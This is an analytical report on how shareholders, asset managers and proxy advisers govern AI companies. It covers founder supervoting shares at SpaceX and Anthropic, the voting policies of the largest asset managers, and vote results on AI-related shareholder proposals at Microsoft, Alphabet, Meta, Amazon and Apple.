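The Council of Institutional Investors asked SpaceX to have a single class of stock or, failing that, to make any extra votes expire within seven years unless each class of shareholders voted to extend them. SpaceX's plan set no expiry date for the extra votes.

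Anthropic's founders own little of their company. Chief executive Dario Amodei had about 2% in August 2026, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic is preparing supervoting shares for its founders before the IPO*. Ten votes per share would not have been enough to give such small holdings a dependable majority, so Anthropic attached the founders' 50.1% of the general vote to one special share, Class F. That share has no claim on profits and keeps the same percentage of the vote however much other stock Anthropic issues.

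Lichtenberg (2026), in *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk*, explains that if most of the founders can't agree on how to vote, the Class F share follows the split among Class A votes, so the public shareholders would in effect decide. The share disappears once the group has had fewer than three founders for 90 days. Until then, a founder can give away 98% of their stock and keep a say in how the group votes.

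The Class F share can defeat any shareholder proposal, but it doesn't control the whole board. Zinner reports in *Anthropic After the IPO* (2026) that the general vote elects three of the seven directors and the Long-Term Benefit Trust elects the other four. Mowshowitz, however, reads the prospectus as letting the founders and employees together overrule the trust. Amazon owns 14.6% of Anthropic and Google owns 13.4%, but their shares carry no vote on general matters. A pension fund that owns Alphabet shares therefore can't press Anthropic by persuading Google to vote its stake.

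### Whom the extra votes protect

In May 2026, before SpaceX or Anthropic listed, Open MIC, a nonprofit that organises shareholder campaigns at technology companies, published *The Case Against Multi-Class Share Structures for AI*. The paper points to social media companies, where it says founders shielded from investors made decisions that harmed the public and produced poor returns. It argues that AI is too important to leave to a few "founder kings", and that investors should press for equal votes before a listing, while the company is still writing the terms and needs their money. Investors turned out to have little leverage even then, as SpaceX and Anthropic each raised a record sum while keeping their founders in control.

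The evidence on returns is mixed. Lichtenberg cites data from Jay Ritter, a finance professor at the University of Florida, on technology companies that have gone public since 1980. Those with more than one class of stock beat comparable stocks by about 19 percentage points over their first three years, while those with a single class trailed by 2.4 points. The extra votes may not be the cause, since founders of promising companies are in the best position to demand them. The Council of Institutional Investors believes the damage comes over the longer term, which a three-year comparison can't test. Tian (2026), in *SpaceX's supervoting shares put a decades-old governance debate back in play*, writes that Warren Buffett and Alphabet's founders used voting control to make decade-long bets that succeeded, and that other founders used it to stay in charge as their companies failed.

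Restraint on AI would be a long-term bet of this kind. Suppose Anthropic's founders wanted to hold back a model for a year because they thought it was dangerous. At a company with one vote per share, investors who disliked the lost revenue could try to vote out the directors. At Anthropic, public shareholders can't elect any director against the founders' wishes. But they would be just as powerless if the founders released the model too early. *Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude* (Popular AI, 2026) says the structure could protect long-term research from demands for quick profit, but also leaves judgments about safety to a small group.

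Whether equal voting would make AI companies more careful depends on how the other investors would vote. Alphabet's results offer Open MIC little support on this point. None of the 2026 AI proposals asked the company to limit development, and even the most popular request for a report won less than 40% of independent votes. Investors with that record would be unlikely to force an unwilling founder to halt development, but they might not punish a cautious founder either. Glass Lewis interprets the low votes on AI oversight as reluctance to override a board without a clear problem, and investors who defer to boards might also defer to one that chose to slow down.

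Extra votes don't protect a cautious founder from the company's creditors. About $70.7 billion of Anthropic's contractual commitments, mostly for computing power, falls due in the twelve months after September 30, 2026, according to Zinner. Its suppliers' contracts determine when it can draw on their financing and what happens if it doesn't pay its rent. The share sales brought in about $117 billion after costs, enough to cover that first year, but if a pause cut revenue for longer, the founders couldn't use the Class F share's votes to cancel what the company owed.

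## How fund managers and proxy advisers decide their votes

At companies without a controlling founder, the largest asset managers have the most influence over a vote. BlackRock, Vanguard and State Street each employ stewardship teams that talk to companies and decide how to vote. These teams almost never support environmental and social proposals, which include most AI proposals.

### One proposal at BlackRock

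Before BlackRock votes on a proposal such as the human rights one on Microsoft's December 8 ballot, it has to work out which votes it controls. One team votes the shares in its index funds and accounts, another votes those in actively managed funds, and some clients direct their own votes. Clients who together hold more than three quarters of the shares BlackRock manages leave the decision to the index team's standard policy, according to BlackRock's *2026 Global Voting Spotlight* (2026).

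Funds also can't vote shares that they have lent out to earn income. BlackRock could recall the shares, but it nearly always expects the lending income to be worth more to clients than the vote. American companies also typically fix the list of eligible voters before they publish the ballot, so BlackRock would have to recall the shares without knowing what it would be voting on.

The team then applies its written policy. In its global principles, BlackRock (2026) asks whether a proposal addresses a material risk, meaning one that may affect the company's long-term financial performance. It may support a request for information about such a risk, especially if the company hasn't already published that information. BlackRock also weighs the cost of meeting the request, compares the company with its peers and rejects proposals that it thinks "micromanage" the company.

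The test of financial materiality excludes harms that fall entirely on outsiders, however large. If a customer used Microsoft's AI to violate human rights, the filers would object to the harm itself, while BlackRock would ask whether the episode could cost Microsoft money through lawsuits, lost contracts or a damaged reputation.

Many proposals fail because the company already has some process for managing the risk. BlackRock gave this reason for most of the environmental and social proposals it rejected in the year to June 2026. For example, it voted against a proposal for a report on the risks of sharing customers' data at Lowe's, the home improvement retailer, because Lowe's had policies on this. BlackRock did not publish a judgment of how well those policies worked. The filers at Microsoft want to know the same about Microsoft's checks on its customers.

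Comparison with other companies may also favour AI developers. *2026 Proxy Season Global Trends* (Castro, Çelikmen and colleagues, 2026) reports that only about 21% of the thousand or so largest American companies had an AI policy by mid-2026, up from 15% a year earlier. A developer with published AI principles is ahead of most large companies, even if its products are far more dangerous than theirs.

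BlackRock's index team has more than 60 professionals and voted on 154,110 proposals in the year to June 2026, or roughly 2,500 per person. Most were routine, and only 982 came from shareholders, so the team has time to consider those individually. It uses outside research but says it follows no proxy adviser's recommendations, and it doesn't discuss its voting plans with other investors.

BlackRock also keeps its decision private until after the meeting, so the filers can't respond to its reasons before the count. It then publishes the vote in an online database, sometimes with a short explanation. American funds must also report their votes for the year ending June 30 to the SEC by August 31. The form covering this December's Microsoft vote is due at the end of August 2027, a little over three months before Microsoft's next meeting if the company keeps its usual schedule.

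### What the three policies say about AI

Vanguard's policy is to judge every proposal case by case, according to the Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance's *Vanguard Capital Management* (2026). The Society for Corporate Governance's *Vanguard Releases Investment Stewardship Report* (2026) reports that, in practice, Vanguard supported none of the 241 environmental and social shareholder proposals it considered at American companies in 2025. Vanguard has since divided its voting between two teams, but their policies for American companies are identical apart from the funds they cover, as the law firm Cooley explains in *Key Updates in BlackRock’s and Vanguard’s 2026 US Proxy Voting Guidelines* (2026).

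State Street Investment Management says in its *Stewardship report 2025* that it will not support a proposal on any topic that the company receiving it has not found material. It also rejects proposals that appear to change the company's strategy or operations, for instance by cutting investment in a product or phasing it out.

| Manager | Grounds for rejecting proposals | Support for environmental and social proposals |
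| --- | --- | --- |
| BlackRock | Conflict with long-term financial value, or micromanagement | 1 of 318 worldwide, year to June 2026 |
| Vanguard | Decided case by case, with an emphasis on financial materiality | 0 of 241 in the US, 2025 |
| State Street | Company hasn't found the topic material, or the request would change its strategy or operations | 7% in the US, 2025 season |

State Street's first rule gives the company considerable control over what its shareholders can ask. If a developer listed AI in general as a business risk but didn't mention losing control of a system, State Street would have to decide whether a request about loss of control concerned a topic the company had recognised.

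In February 2026, the shareholder campaign group Majority Action reported in *AI Stewardship in Motion* that it found no explicit mention of AI in the voting policies of the 25 largest American asset managers or the 25 largest public pension funds. This appears to hold for the three largest managers. BlackRock's 2026 global principles don't mention AI, and Cooley lists no AI provision among that year's changes to BlackRock's and Vanguard's American policies. State Street revised its policy in April, but *State Street Investment Management Provides US-Specific Guidelines for 2026* (Morrison, 2026) doesn't list AI among the changes. A few smaller pension funds do have AI provisions.

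The managers discuss AI with companies. State Street spoke to Microsoft about it in the third quarter of 2025 and reported that the conversation focused on data centers, clean energy and the electricity grid. State Street encouraged disclosure on topics material to Microsoft's business and asked how the board oversaw them. The only outcome it recorded was that it acknowledged Microsoft's willingness to talk and the disclosures Microsoft had provided.

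A proposal to halt or delay an AI model would almost certainly fail under these policies. State Street's rule against changing product lines covers it directly. BlackRock says it doesn't direct a company's strategy, and Vanguard's policy contains a similar statement, according to Chang's *2026 Vanguard US Policy Updates*.

The same deference could help a company that chose restraint on its own. In the year to June 2026, BlackRock voted on 61 proposals to reverse or limit what companies were doing about environmental and social risks, and supported none. It might also decline to support a proposal for an AI developer to drop its safety rules.

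But this protection probably depends on the share price. BlackRock says it generally supports boards at well-governed companies that "deliver strong financial returns over time". Morrison reports that State Street's April revision made shareholder returns relative to other companies a factor in some of its voting rules. So if a developer paused for a year and fell behind its rivals, even managers who had no objection to the pause could stop supporting its directors.

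### How much a proxy adviser's recommendation matters

Smaller managers have fewer staff, so they have more reason to rely on ISS or Glass Lewis. ISS judges environmental and social proposals case by case, mainly on whether carrying them out would protect or increase shareholder value. Glass Lewis's American guidelines have included a section on AI oversight since 2025. Glass Lewis generally doesn't base its recommendations on AI oversight, but it may recommend voting against the directors responsible if poor oversight has materially harmed shareholders.

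San Francisco's public pension fund uses nearly the same test, in wording that Majority Action reprints. The test is reasonable for a failure such as a data leak, after which the company can replace a director and improve its controls, but it is poor for catastrophic risk because investors would act only after the harm had happened.

Support for proposals is much higher when ISS recommends them. Cooley's *2026 Proxy Season Highlights* (2026) gives these averages for companies in the Russell 3000, an index that covers most of the American stock market:

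| Type of proposal | ISS in favour | ISS against |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Social | 34% | 10% |
| Environmental | 33% | 14% |
| Governance | 41% | 17% |
| From opponents of ESG | 24% | 3% |

Cooley notes that the figures show a correlation, so they don't establish that ISS's backing adds 24 points to support for a social proposal. ISS and investors read the same proposals, and both are likely to favor a modest request to a company with an obvious problem. Investors also influence ISS, which consulted them extensively before drawing up its 2026 policy, according to Walsh in *ISS Announces 2026 Benchmark Proxy Voting Guidelines*. Some of the agreement therefore comes from ISS adopting views its clients already held.

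The largest managers' voting records also limit ISS's influence. Suppose BlackRock, Vanguard and State Street cast 27% of the votes at Microsoft, all of them against a proposal. The proposal would then need 47% of the remaining votes to reach 34% overall, but only 14% of them to reach 10%. ISS could affect the result only by influencing those other investors.

Investors ignore ISS in director elections when they disagree with it. At companies that went public after 2015, ISS opposed 36.2% of the board's candidates in 2026, about three times the rate across the index. Candidates at those companies still averaged 92.9% support. Cooley suggests this is because ownership at young companies is concentrated and large investors give them more time to improve their governance. SpaceX and Anthropic are young public companies with concentrated voting power, so a recommendation against their directors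 would probably have little effect too.

### Who may decide the votes next

The advisers are under political pressure. In Executive Order 14366, signed in December 2025, President Trump accused them of putting political aims ahead of investors' returns. The order tells the SEC to review its rules on proxy advisers and consider making them register as investment advisers, and it asks the Federal Trade Commission to look for breaches of competition law. This scrutiny gives advisers reason to be wary of recommending contested proposals, and opponents could easily call a request about AI and human rights political. If advisers became more reluctant to support AI proposals, those proposals would lose some votes among investors who follow the advisers, though not the full 24 points.

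Glass Lewis is also giving up its standard voting policy after the 2026 season and will use AI to help clients develop their own, according to Majority Action. Until now, filers who persuaded Glass Lewis could win over many of its clients at once. With separate policies, they would have to persuade more investors individually. But a pension fund that worries about AI could instruct Glass Lewis to treat AI proposals more favourably. The overall effect on support for these proposals will depend heavily on what clients without strong views choose.

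Majority Action reports that JPMorgan and Wells Fargo are replacing proxy advisers with internal AI systems that will make voting decisions. Brian Daly, who directs the SEC's investment management division, has suggested that managers could use AI agents to recommend votes and to cast them. AI agents could make careful voting affordable for a small manager. They could compare a proposal with hundreds of pages of company disclosures, which might take an analyst days, and apply a policy written for that manager alone.

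The risk is that a system trained on past votes will repeat them. A system trained on BlackRock's 318 decisions on environmental and social proposals could match 317 of them by always voting no. It might then reject a well-founded AI proposal because investors had rejected weaker ones. Majority Action also warns about invented facts and about decisions that nobody can explain to clients. A manager may also have a conflict of interest if it builds its system on a model from a developer whose shares it votes.

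Clients can also make some voting decisions instead of leaving them to the managers. Under State Street's programme, a client chooses a voting policy written by an outside firm, and State Street follows it when voting that client's portion of the fund. A client with 2% of a fund would control 2% of the fund's votes at Microsoft. State Street offers this for more than 80% of its eligible index-fund shares. It has a separate service for clients who want more attention to climate, nature, human rights or diversity.

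Giving clients more choice of voting policy won't necessarily mean more votes for AI proposals. In 2023 State Street Global Advisors, as the firm was then called, added an option to vote as each company's board recommends. Vanguard offers clients in its pilot programme a policy from the adviser Egan-Jones that rejects proposals based on environmental, social or political considerations unless they directly contribute to the company's revenue. That policy would, almost by definition, reject a proposal asking a company to show restraint on AI.

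The effect is small so far in either direction. In June 2026, BlackRock clients with $3.96 trillion of index-fund shares could choose a voting policy, but only those with $923 billion, or 10.5% of all the index-fund shares BlackRock manages, had done so. If the same proportion applied to BlackRock's 8.09% stake in Microsoft and 80% of all shares voted, these clients would control about one percentage point of the result. If every eligible client joined, they would control between four and five points. That would be enough to change how a board interprets a close result, but far too little to pass a proposal that the managers opposed.

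## Proposals on misinformation, training data, energy and board oversight

The big asset managers' voting policies allow them to support one kind of AI proposal, a request for information about a risk to the company's own finances. Filers have mostly written their proposals to meet this condition. Besides military and police customers, the main subjects of these proposals since late 2023 have been misinformation, the data that developers use to train AI, data centers' electricity use, and which part of the board supervises AI.

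### False information

Krist Novoselic, the former Nirvana bassist, presented one of the earliest of these proposals at Microsoft's annual meeting on December 7, 2023. *Generative AI is in the crosshairs at Meta and Alphabet annual meetings* (Goldman, 2024) reports that he accused the company of "releasing this nascent technology without the appropriate guardrails" and said the rush to market seemed to put short-term profit first.

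Arjuna Capital, an investment firm that campaigns on ESG issues and works with Open MIC, filed a proposal asking Microsoft to report annually on its role in spreading misinformation connected to AI. The proposal complained that Microsoft was moving too fast but didn't ask it to slow down. It received 21% of the vote.

Arjuna filed proposals on the same concern at Meta and Alphabet in 2024. At Meta, Arjuna and its co-filer, Open MIC, requested a report on the risks that AI-generated falsehoods posed to the company's "operations and finances, and to public welfare", on what Meta planned to do about the harm, and on how it would measure success. In ESG Investor's *AI Proposals Ask Tech Giants to go “Beyond Platitudes”*, Arjuna's Julia Cedarholm complained that technology companies had offered only platitudes about ethical AI.

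Both boards recommended voting against the proposals. Meta's board cited its "five pillars of Responsible AI" and its spending on safety, and called the requested report unnecessary. Alphabet's board cited its risk frameworks, product policies and testing before launch. In the passages Goldman quotes, neither board gave a figure for how well these measures worked, the information Arjuna had asked for.

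The Meta proposal got 17% of the vote. Mark Zuckerberg had about 61% of the votes, so if he cast them all against it, roughly 44% of the remaining votes supported it. The proposal also failed at Alphabet.

ExxonMobil had sued Arjuna earlier that year over a shareholder proposal requesting climate targets. It was still pursuing the case in the spring, after Arjuna had promised never to file such a proposal at the company again.

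Glass Lewis supported the misinformation proposal when it returned to Microsoft's ballot in December 2024. Its *Proxy Paper* (2024) said that information about the company's exposure could help shareholders make decisions. A year later, Microsoft's ballot had no proposal on the subject.

The misinformation proposal returned at Alphabet in 2026 in a different form. The filers asked the board to hire an outside party to assess what more the company could do to reduce false information. The proposal received 9.3% of the vote, according to the entry *Report on Generative Artificial Intelligence Misinformation and Disinformation* in the proposal database of the Principles for Responsible Investment, an investor network.

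The filers' supporting statement includes a US senator's demand that Google shut down Gemma, one of its AI models. In October 2025 she said Gemma had invented serious criminal allegations about her and told Google, "Shut it down until you can control it." Google removed Gemma from its AI Studio platform. The filers cited the episode as a risk to Alphabet's business but asked only for an assessment. Google had also taken down Gemini's image generator in 2024, after it produced historically inaccurate pictures. Both withdrawals followed public criticism of a particular failure, not a shareholder vote.

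### How Apple uses AI

A proposal at Apple won more support than any of these. In February 2024, 37.5% of the vote supported a request for a transparency report on the company's use of AI in its business operations. An index fund of the AFL-CIO, the largest federation of American labor unions, filed the proposal out of concern about the risk to workers. Apple recommended a vote against it. The SEC had already ruled that Apple could not keep the proposal off the ballot, and Goldman describes the ruling as a victory for supporters of AI transparency in general.

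Paramount, Netflix and Warner Bros. Discovery also faced AI proposals that year. Glass Lewis thinks this was probably because AI had been central to the actors' and writers' strikes of 2023.

The Apple result shows that an AI proposal can win well over a third of the votes at a large company. But the proposal asked for a report on how Apple uses AI as an employer, which Apple could have published without changing anything it built. The result is therefore weak evidence about what the same investors would support at a company whose main risk comes from the AI it develops.

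### Training data

The next proposal to draw large support came from the conservative National Legal and Policy Center (2024), which asked Microsoft in December 2024 to report on the risks of how it obtains data to train AI. The proposal received 36.2% of the vote, according to PRI's *Report on AI Data Sourcing Accountability*.

NLPC's wording closely resembles Arjuna's. In the version it filed at Alphabet, reprinted in PRI's *Report on AI data usage oversight at Google Inc. (Alphabet Inc.)*, NLPC also asks about risks to the company's "operations and finances, and to public welfare", the steps the company is taking, and how it measures whether those steps work. The main difference is the source of the risk, which for NLPC is the "unethical or improper usage of external data" in developing, training and deploying AI.

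NLPC argues in its supporting statement that developers are running short of good data on the open internet and may turn to personal information, copyrighted works or customers' business secrets. It cites an inquiry by Ireland's data protection regulator into one of Alphabet's AI models, and Google's settlement of a lawsuit that sought at least $5 billion for tracking people who were browsing in private mode. NLPC also objects to Alphabet's ties to American intelligence agencies, a more distinctively conservative complaint.

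NLPC presents Alphabet as a strong competitor in an "AI arms race" and says that developers who handle data ethically will gain customers' trust. It does not argue for slower AI development, but a developer that took its complaint seriously might have to license more data or train on less of it, which could delay a model. The proposal leaves that choice to management.

Support at Microsoft fell to 13.4% in December 2025, when the National Legal and Policy Center (2025) sponsored the request again. Support hardly changed at the other two companies, going from 12.4% in 2025 to 12.3% in 2026 at Alphabet and from 9.9% to 10.2% at Meta.

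The founders cast about 60% of the votes counted on the Alphabet proposal in 2026, so the 12.3% it received represents about 31% of everyone else's votes. The request did much better among Alphabet's outside investors than it had at Microsoft six months earlier. Since investors can't simply have tired of the subject, something particular to Microsoft probably changed, perhaps the proxy advisers' recommendations or the amount Microsoft had disclosed.

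Rule 14a-8 allows a shareholder only one proposal per meeting, and in 2026 NLPC used its one at Microsoft to ask the company to promise to preserve proposal rights. Microsoft agreed in a settlement, without a vote. *Shareholder Proposals Concerning... Shareholder Proposals* (Mr. CorpGov, 2026) notes that NLPC also filed the request at Procter & Gamble and Oracle.

Other conservative proposals about AI have received very little support. One on Microsoft's 2025 ballot asked how the company oversees the risk that generative AI is biased against religious or political views. It received 0.69% of the vote (text in PRI's *Report on Risks of Censorship in Generative Artificial Intelligence at Microsoft Corporation*). The National Center for Public Policy Research's *2025-2026 Microsoft Proposal* (2025) sought an audit of whether a free, AI-based cybersecurity programme for European governments could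 contribute to censorship. It received 0.79%.

### Energy and climate goals

Amazon, Alphabet and Meta all promised to cut their greenhouse gas emissions before the AI boom multiplied their demand for electricity. In 2026, shareholders at each company asked for a report on how the company would keep those promises given the growth of AI and data centers. *Shareholders Press Big Tech Over AI Energy Use and Climate Goals* (Raimonde, 2026) lists the filers as As You Sow, Mercy Investment Services, Presbyterian Life & Witness and Trillium Asset Management.

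Alphabet aims to halve its emissions from their 2019 level by 2030, but by 2024 they had risen 51%, according to the supporting statement in PRI's *Enhanced Disclosure of Climate Transition Plans*. To meet the goal, it would have to cut its 2024 emissions by two thirds in six years while building more data centers. The filers suggested that Alphabet publish contingency plans, test how its strategy would hold up if things went wrong, and estimate how much carbon it would have to remove from the air to make up the difference.

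All three boards replied that they already published enough about climate. The proposal got 18.4% of the vote at Amazon, 7.4% at Alphabet and 6.9% at Meta, though most of the difference comes from the founders' extra votes at Alphabet and Meta. Amazon pointed out that its shareholders' support had fallen from 20.1% the year before.

The filers want commitments as well as a report. Kelly Poole of As You Sow told Raimonde that the companies should commit to ensuring that nobody builds new fossil fuel plants to power their data centers. Poole also said that the vote percentage matters less than the chance to signal concern and educate other investors. That may be true, but the campaign is hard to judge by that standard because almost any result would count as a signal.

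Alphabet might conclude in an honest report that it can't meet its climate goal and carry out its building plans. It would then have to buy much more clean power, build less or abandon the goal. The proposal doesn't specify which Alphabet should do. It assumes the planned data centers will be built, and Trillium's Andrea Ranger told Raimonde that shareholders wanted a strategy that preserved both the climate goals and "leadership in the AI economy."

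One financial argument for building fewer data centers is unrelated to the dangers of AI. Jill Fisch, a professor of business law at the University of Pennsylvania, told Raimonde that opposition from local communities could delay or stop data centers and that drawing attention to this risk might affect share prices. A company that built fewer data centers for this reason would probably train its models more slowly, but this wouldn't count as restraint because the company would be avoiding a bad investment.

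In a related campaign at Microsoft, former employees Holly and Will Alpine asked for a report on the climate and financial risks of supplying AI tools to customers for oil and gas production. As You Sow's *Microsoft AGM* (2025) presents their argument that Microsoft markets itself as a climate leader while ignoring the emissions its tools make possible. Glass Lewis opposed the request in 2024. Manifest recorded 9.6% support for it that year, and support fell to 8.75% in 2025.

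In June 2026 Trillium filed a broader proposal that included the issue, asking Microsoft to disclose more about how it will manage its climate commitments. The proposal's text, in As You Sow's *Microsoft Corp* (2026), suggests that the company report on its efforts to reduce emissions from AI products developed for fossil fuel extraction. It also notes that Microsoft's emissions have risen 23% since 2020, although the company aims to halve them by 2030.

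### Who on the board is responsible

The Shareholder Association for Research and Education (SHARE), a Canadian nonprofit that represents investors, has made two different requests to Alphabet. One came in June 2025, when SHARE, NLPC and Inspire Investing each asked the company to study the risks of its AI. Their requests covered free speech, public welfare and human rights. Bloomberg Law's *Alphabet Rejects Studying AI Risk on Human Rights, Free Speech* (2025) reported that all three failed.

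Four months later, however, in October 2025, Alphabet's board removed oversight of civil and human rights from the charter that defines a board committee's duties. The board had formally given the committee that responsibility in 2020. SHARE (2026) objected that no committee was now clearly responsible for these risks.

SHARE's second proposal, for the 2026 meeting, asked the board to add AI to the audit committee's charter. The American fund manager Parnassus Investments and the Danish pension fund PFA joined SHARE in filing it. Under the text in PRI's *Formal Oversight of AI Development and Deployment at Google Inc. (Alphabet Inc.)*, the committee would oversee "responsible development and deployment", including AI risks to the human rights of users and others. It would also discuss significant matters with the full board and review how Alphabet carried out its own AI policies.

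The filers said Microsoft, Meta, Cisco and several other companies had already given a board committee this job. They also pointed to a $68 million settlement over claims that Google Assistant had recorded private conversations without consent. Alphabet's board recommended voting against the proposal, which received 3.7% of the vote.

This was less than a third of the support for NLPC's training data report at the same meeting. Glass Lewis attributes the result to investors' reluctance to override a board unless the filer has identified a clear problem and proposed a sensible solution. It adds that some investors may worry that audit committees already have too much to do.

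The rest of Alphabet's ballot fits this explanation fairly well. The proposals for reports on training data, misinformation and climate got 12.3%, 9.3% and 7.4% of the vote, all about twice SHARE's vote or more. A more prescriptive AI proposal at Amazon, for an advisory council focused on workers, got 0.001%.

But investors are willing to prescribe how a company governs itself when they see a defect. At the same Alphabet meeting, 31.2% of all votes, and a large majority of outside investors' votes, were for ending the founders' extra voting power, a far bigger change than adding a duty to a charter. The important part of Glass Lewis's explanation is therefore the need for a clear problem, and SHARE's case for one was weak. It could show that the board had dropped a duty from a charter, but its proposal said only that the charter was "unclear" about whether the board formally oversaw AI. An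 investor could reasonably assume that Alphabet's directors discuss AI a good deal, whatever the charter says.

NLPC's politics don't explain its advantage. The censorship proposals won less than 1% of the vote, which suggests that investors who vote for conservative causes as such own few of Microsoft's shares, and Alphabet's ownership is probably similar. Most of NLPC's support must have come from ordinary institutions, including some that regularly back environmental and social requests. The asset managers Anima and Kutxabank Gestion announced that they would vote for NLPC's proposal at Microsoft in 2024 and for the climate and misinformation proposals at Alphabet in 2026. Glass Lewis also backed NLPC's Microsoft proposal, but at the same meeting it rejected the group's campaign against the director Reid Hoffman, whom NLPC accused of "abrasive, off-putting campaign activism".

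If Glass Lewis recommended the training data report at Alphabet and opposed SHARE's proposal, some of the gap in support came from clients following its advice, and the reasons it gives for investors' behavior are partly its own. The comparison also includes very few proposals about oversight. Even so, the results suggest that a proposal to limit AI development would get little support, since it would override a board's judgment far more than SHARE's did.

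### Microsoft's next ballot

Microsoft's shareholders vote again on December 8, 2026, and the resubmission thresholds have probably shaped the ballot. Of the six shareholder proposals in 2025, the two on censorship fell short of the 5% that a proposal needs after one vote. The requests on training data and on oil and gas had each gone to a vote at least twice and fell short of the 15% or more they needed. Microsoft could therefore exclude any of these four if they were resubmitted. Only the two human rights proposals, one on customers and one on data centers in countries with poor human rights records, got enough votes to return under any threshold.

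The customer proposal is back as Proposal 5. ISS and Glass Lewis have advised against two requests for human rights reports that concern Israel, according to an Anti-Defamation League release that Targeted News Service carried on December 5, so the ballot has at least two requests for human rights reports. As You Sow lists Trillium's climate proposal as filed, but it may not have reached the ballot.

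### Has anyone put restraint to a vote?

The requests in this section all belong to the two mildest steps on the scale from reports to limits on development:

| Request | Votes in favour | Step |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Misinformation | Microsoft 21% (2023); Meta 17% (2024); Alphabet 9.3% (2026) | Report |
| AI in business operations | Apple 37.5% (2024) | Report |
| Training data | Microsoft 36.2% (2024), 13.4% (2025); Alphabet 12.3%, Meta 10.2% (2026) | Report |
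| Religious and political bias in AI | Microsoft 0.69% (2025) | Report |
| Censorship risk in a European security programme | Microsoft 0.79% (2025) | Report |
| Climate goals and data centers | Amazon 18.4%, Alphabet 7.4%, Meta 6.9% (2026) | Report |
| AI for oil and gas | Microsoft 9.6% (2024), 8.75% (2025) | Report |
| AI in the audit committee's charter | Alphabet 3.7% (2026) | Oversight |
| Workers' advisory council on AI | Amazon 0.001% (2026) | Oversight |

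Wider surveys don't show a vote on restraining AI development either. Hong's *A Look at AI-Related Shareholder Proposals at U.S. Companies, 2022-2025* lists the subjects that ISS found on American ballots from 2022 to mid-2025, including child safety, water, targeted advertising, weapons and the effects of automation on workers. The list doesn't mention slowing or pausing development, capping the computing power used in training, or publishing a level of catastrophic risk at which a developer would stop. Glass Lewis's review of AI proposals at Alphabet, Amazon and Meta from 2024 to 2026 doesn't mention any of these either. At Microsoft, all twelve shareholder proposals on the 2024 and 2025 ballots asked for a report, an assessment or an audit.

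Shareholders of the big AI developers have therefore probably never voted on restraint, but this evidence doesn't prove it. Hong says the list of subjects is incomplete, and both surveys group proposals by topic, so an unusual demand could be listed under a heading such as "board oversight". To settle the question, someone would have to read every proposal in the companies' proxy statements, and even those would omit requests that companies excluded or filers withdrew.

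The low votes for AI proposals show how investors responded to requests for reports and, in two cases, for changes in oversight. If no proposal has asked companies for restraint, the votes can't show that investors rejected it. Some of the people behind the proposals clearly wanted more than they requested. Novoselic attacked the rush to market, and Open MIC's Jessica Dheere told ESG Investor that companies should not put speed of development and market share above everything else. They still asked for reports, which was sensible because the rules let companies exclude proposals about products and investors dislike overriding boards.

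A filer could address restraint more directly while still requesting only a report. The proposal could ask a developer to disclose which test results would lead it to stop training or withhold a model, and who would make that decision. Publishing the answer would not by itself commit the company to anything, which would weaken the objection that shareholders were running the business. The board would probably reply that its existing policies already cover the subject, as Meta's did in 2024, but investors could still vote on whether they want this information.

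## Proposals on military, police and surveillance customers

Shareholders of a big AI developer have voted at least once on whether to limit how its technology is used. In May 2019, investors led by an order of Catholic sisters asked Amazon's board to stop selling facial recognition to government agencies unless the board concluded, from independent evidence, that the technology didn't contribute to violations of civil and human rights. The proposal concerned Rekognition, an image analysis service that Amazon was selling to police. When the American Civil Liberties Union tested Rekognition in 2018 on photographs of members of Congress, it wrongly matched 28 of them with people in arrest photographs.

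Amazon tried to exclude the proposed ban from the ballot, but SEC staff refused, and it got 2.4% of the vote. Another proposal at the same meeting, which asked only for an independent study of the same product's risks, got 27.5%. Jeff Bezos held about 16% of the shares, but leaving out his votes would raise support for the ban only to about 3%. Investors seldom vote on a strong and a mild version of the same request on the same day, so this is unusually direct evidence that some investors will back a study of a product but not restrictions on its sale.

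A year later, on June 10, 2020, Amazon announced a one-year moratorium on police use of Rekognition, which it later extended indefinitely. Two weeks before the announcement, shareholders had voted down requests for reports on how customers used Amazon's technology. In those two weeks, protests over the police killing of George Floyd spread across the United States and IBM left the facial recognition business. Investors had raised the issue with Amazon since 2018 and may have made it more willing to act, but the timing suggests that the protests prompted the moratorium. The moratorium was narrower than the 2019 request because it covered the police and left other government agencies free to buy Rekognition.

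### Microsoft and the Israeli military

In February 2025 the Associated Press reported that the Israeli military's use of commercial AI products had risen nearly 200-fold after the Hamas attack of October 7, 2023, and described Microsoft's close partnership with Israel's defense ministry. Microsoft first publicly acknowledged its part in the war on May 15, according to an AP story in Fortune. In that statement, Microsoft (2025) said it had found no evidence that anyone had used its AI or its cloud service, Azure, to target or harm people in Gaza. It added that it couldn't see what customers did with its software on their own servers, or what the ministry ran on other companies' clouds.

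Fifty-nine shareholders with more than $80 million of Microsoft stock filed a proposal on July 1, according to their brief, *Risky Business* (2025). They asked for a report on how well the company's human rights due diligence worked. Due diligence here means the checks a company makes to find and prevent harm connected to its business.

Five weeks later, on August 6, the Guardian reported that an Israeli military unit was using Azure to store recordings of phone calls obtained through mass surveillance of Palestinians in Gaza and the West Bank. Microsoft's standard terms forbid such use. On August 15 the company hired the law firm Covington & Burling to investigate. KIRO 7's *One year after protest, organizers say Microsoft still needs to cut ties* (2026) reports that employees, former employees and local activists set up an encampment at Microsoft's headquarters that month.

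On September 25, Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, told staff in *Update on ongoing Microsoft review* that the company had disabled some cloud storage and AI services for a unit within Israel's defense ministry. Investigators had examined Microsoft's own business records, without opening the customer's files, and found evidence supporting "elements" of the Guardian's story, including the ministry's use of Azure storage in the Netherlands. Microsoft kept its other work for Israel, including cybersecurity. The filers say the Israeli military had at least 635 active subscriptions.

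The proposal got 26.34% of the shareholder vote on December 5, according to PRI's *Report on Human Rights Due Diligence at Microsoft Corporation*. Glass Lewis had opposed it, but ISS had recommended it, which GeekWire called rare for a first-time filing.

Microsoft published its final account, *Summary of 2025 External Investigation and Follow Up*, on June 4, 2026. The summary repeated the September findings and set out five areas of work. Microsoft said it would strengthen the reviews it conducts before signing national security contracts and examine more closely how it manages employees who hold foreign security clearances. It would also review its use policies periodically, give staff more guidance on them, and maintain a new channel for employees' concerns.

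The clearances may matter more than their place in a list suggests, because an employee with another government's clearance may be unable to tell Microsoft what a customer is doing. The New Arab's *Microsoft sacks head of Israeli branch over Israeli army's use of Azure* (2026) cites a report in the Israeli newspaper Globes that Microsoft had dismissed the head of its Israeli subsidiary after an internal investigation. The Decoder's *Microsoft tightens rules for conflict zones after investigation into Israel's military use* points out that Microsoft's summary doesn't mention any departures.

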